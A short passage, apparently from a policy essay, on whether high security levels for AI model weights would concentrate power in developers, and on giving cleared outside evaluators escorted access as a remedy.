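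Strict security could concentrate power inside companies too. Only a few rich developers could afford SL5, and a small group of cleared employees would control models that outsiders could neither use nor examine. Giving outside evaluators clearance and requiring an independent person to approve the most sensitive operations would be a better remedy than keeping security weak, which would give the same models to any state or criminal group that stole them. The draft standard already allows uncleared visitors to enter with an escort, so evaluators could work inside a secure building without being able to remove the weights. But the developer could still refuse to let them in unless a law gave them a right to enter.
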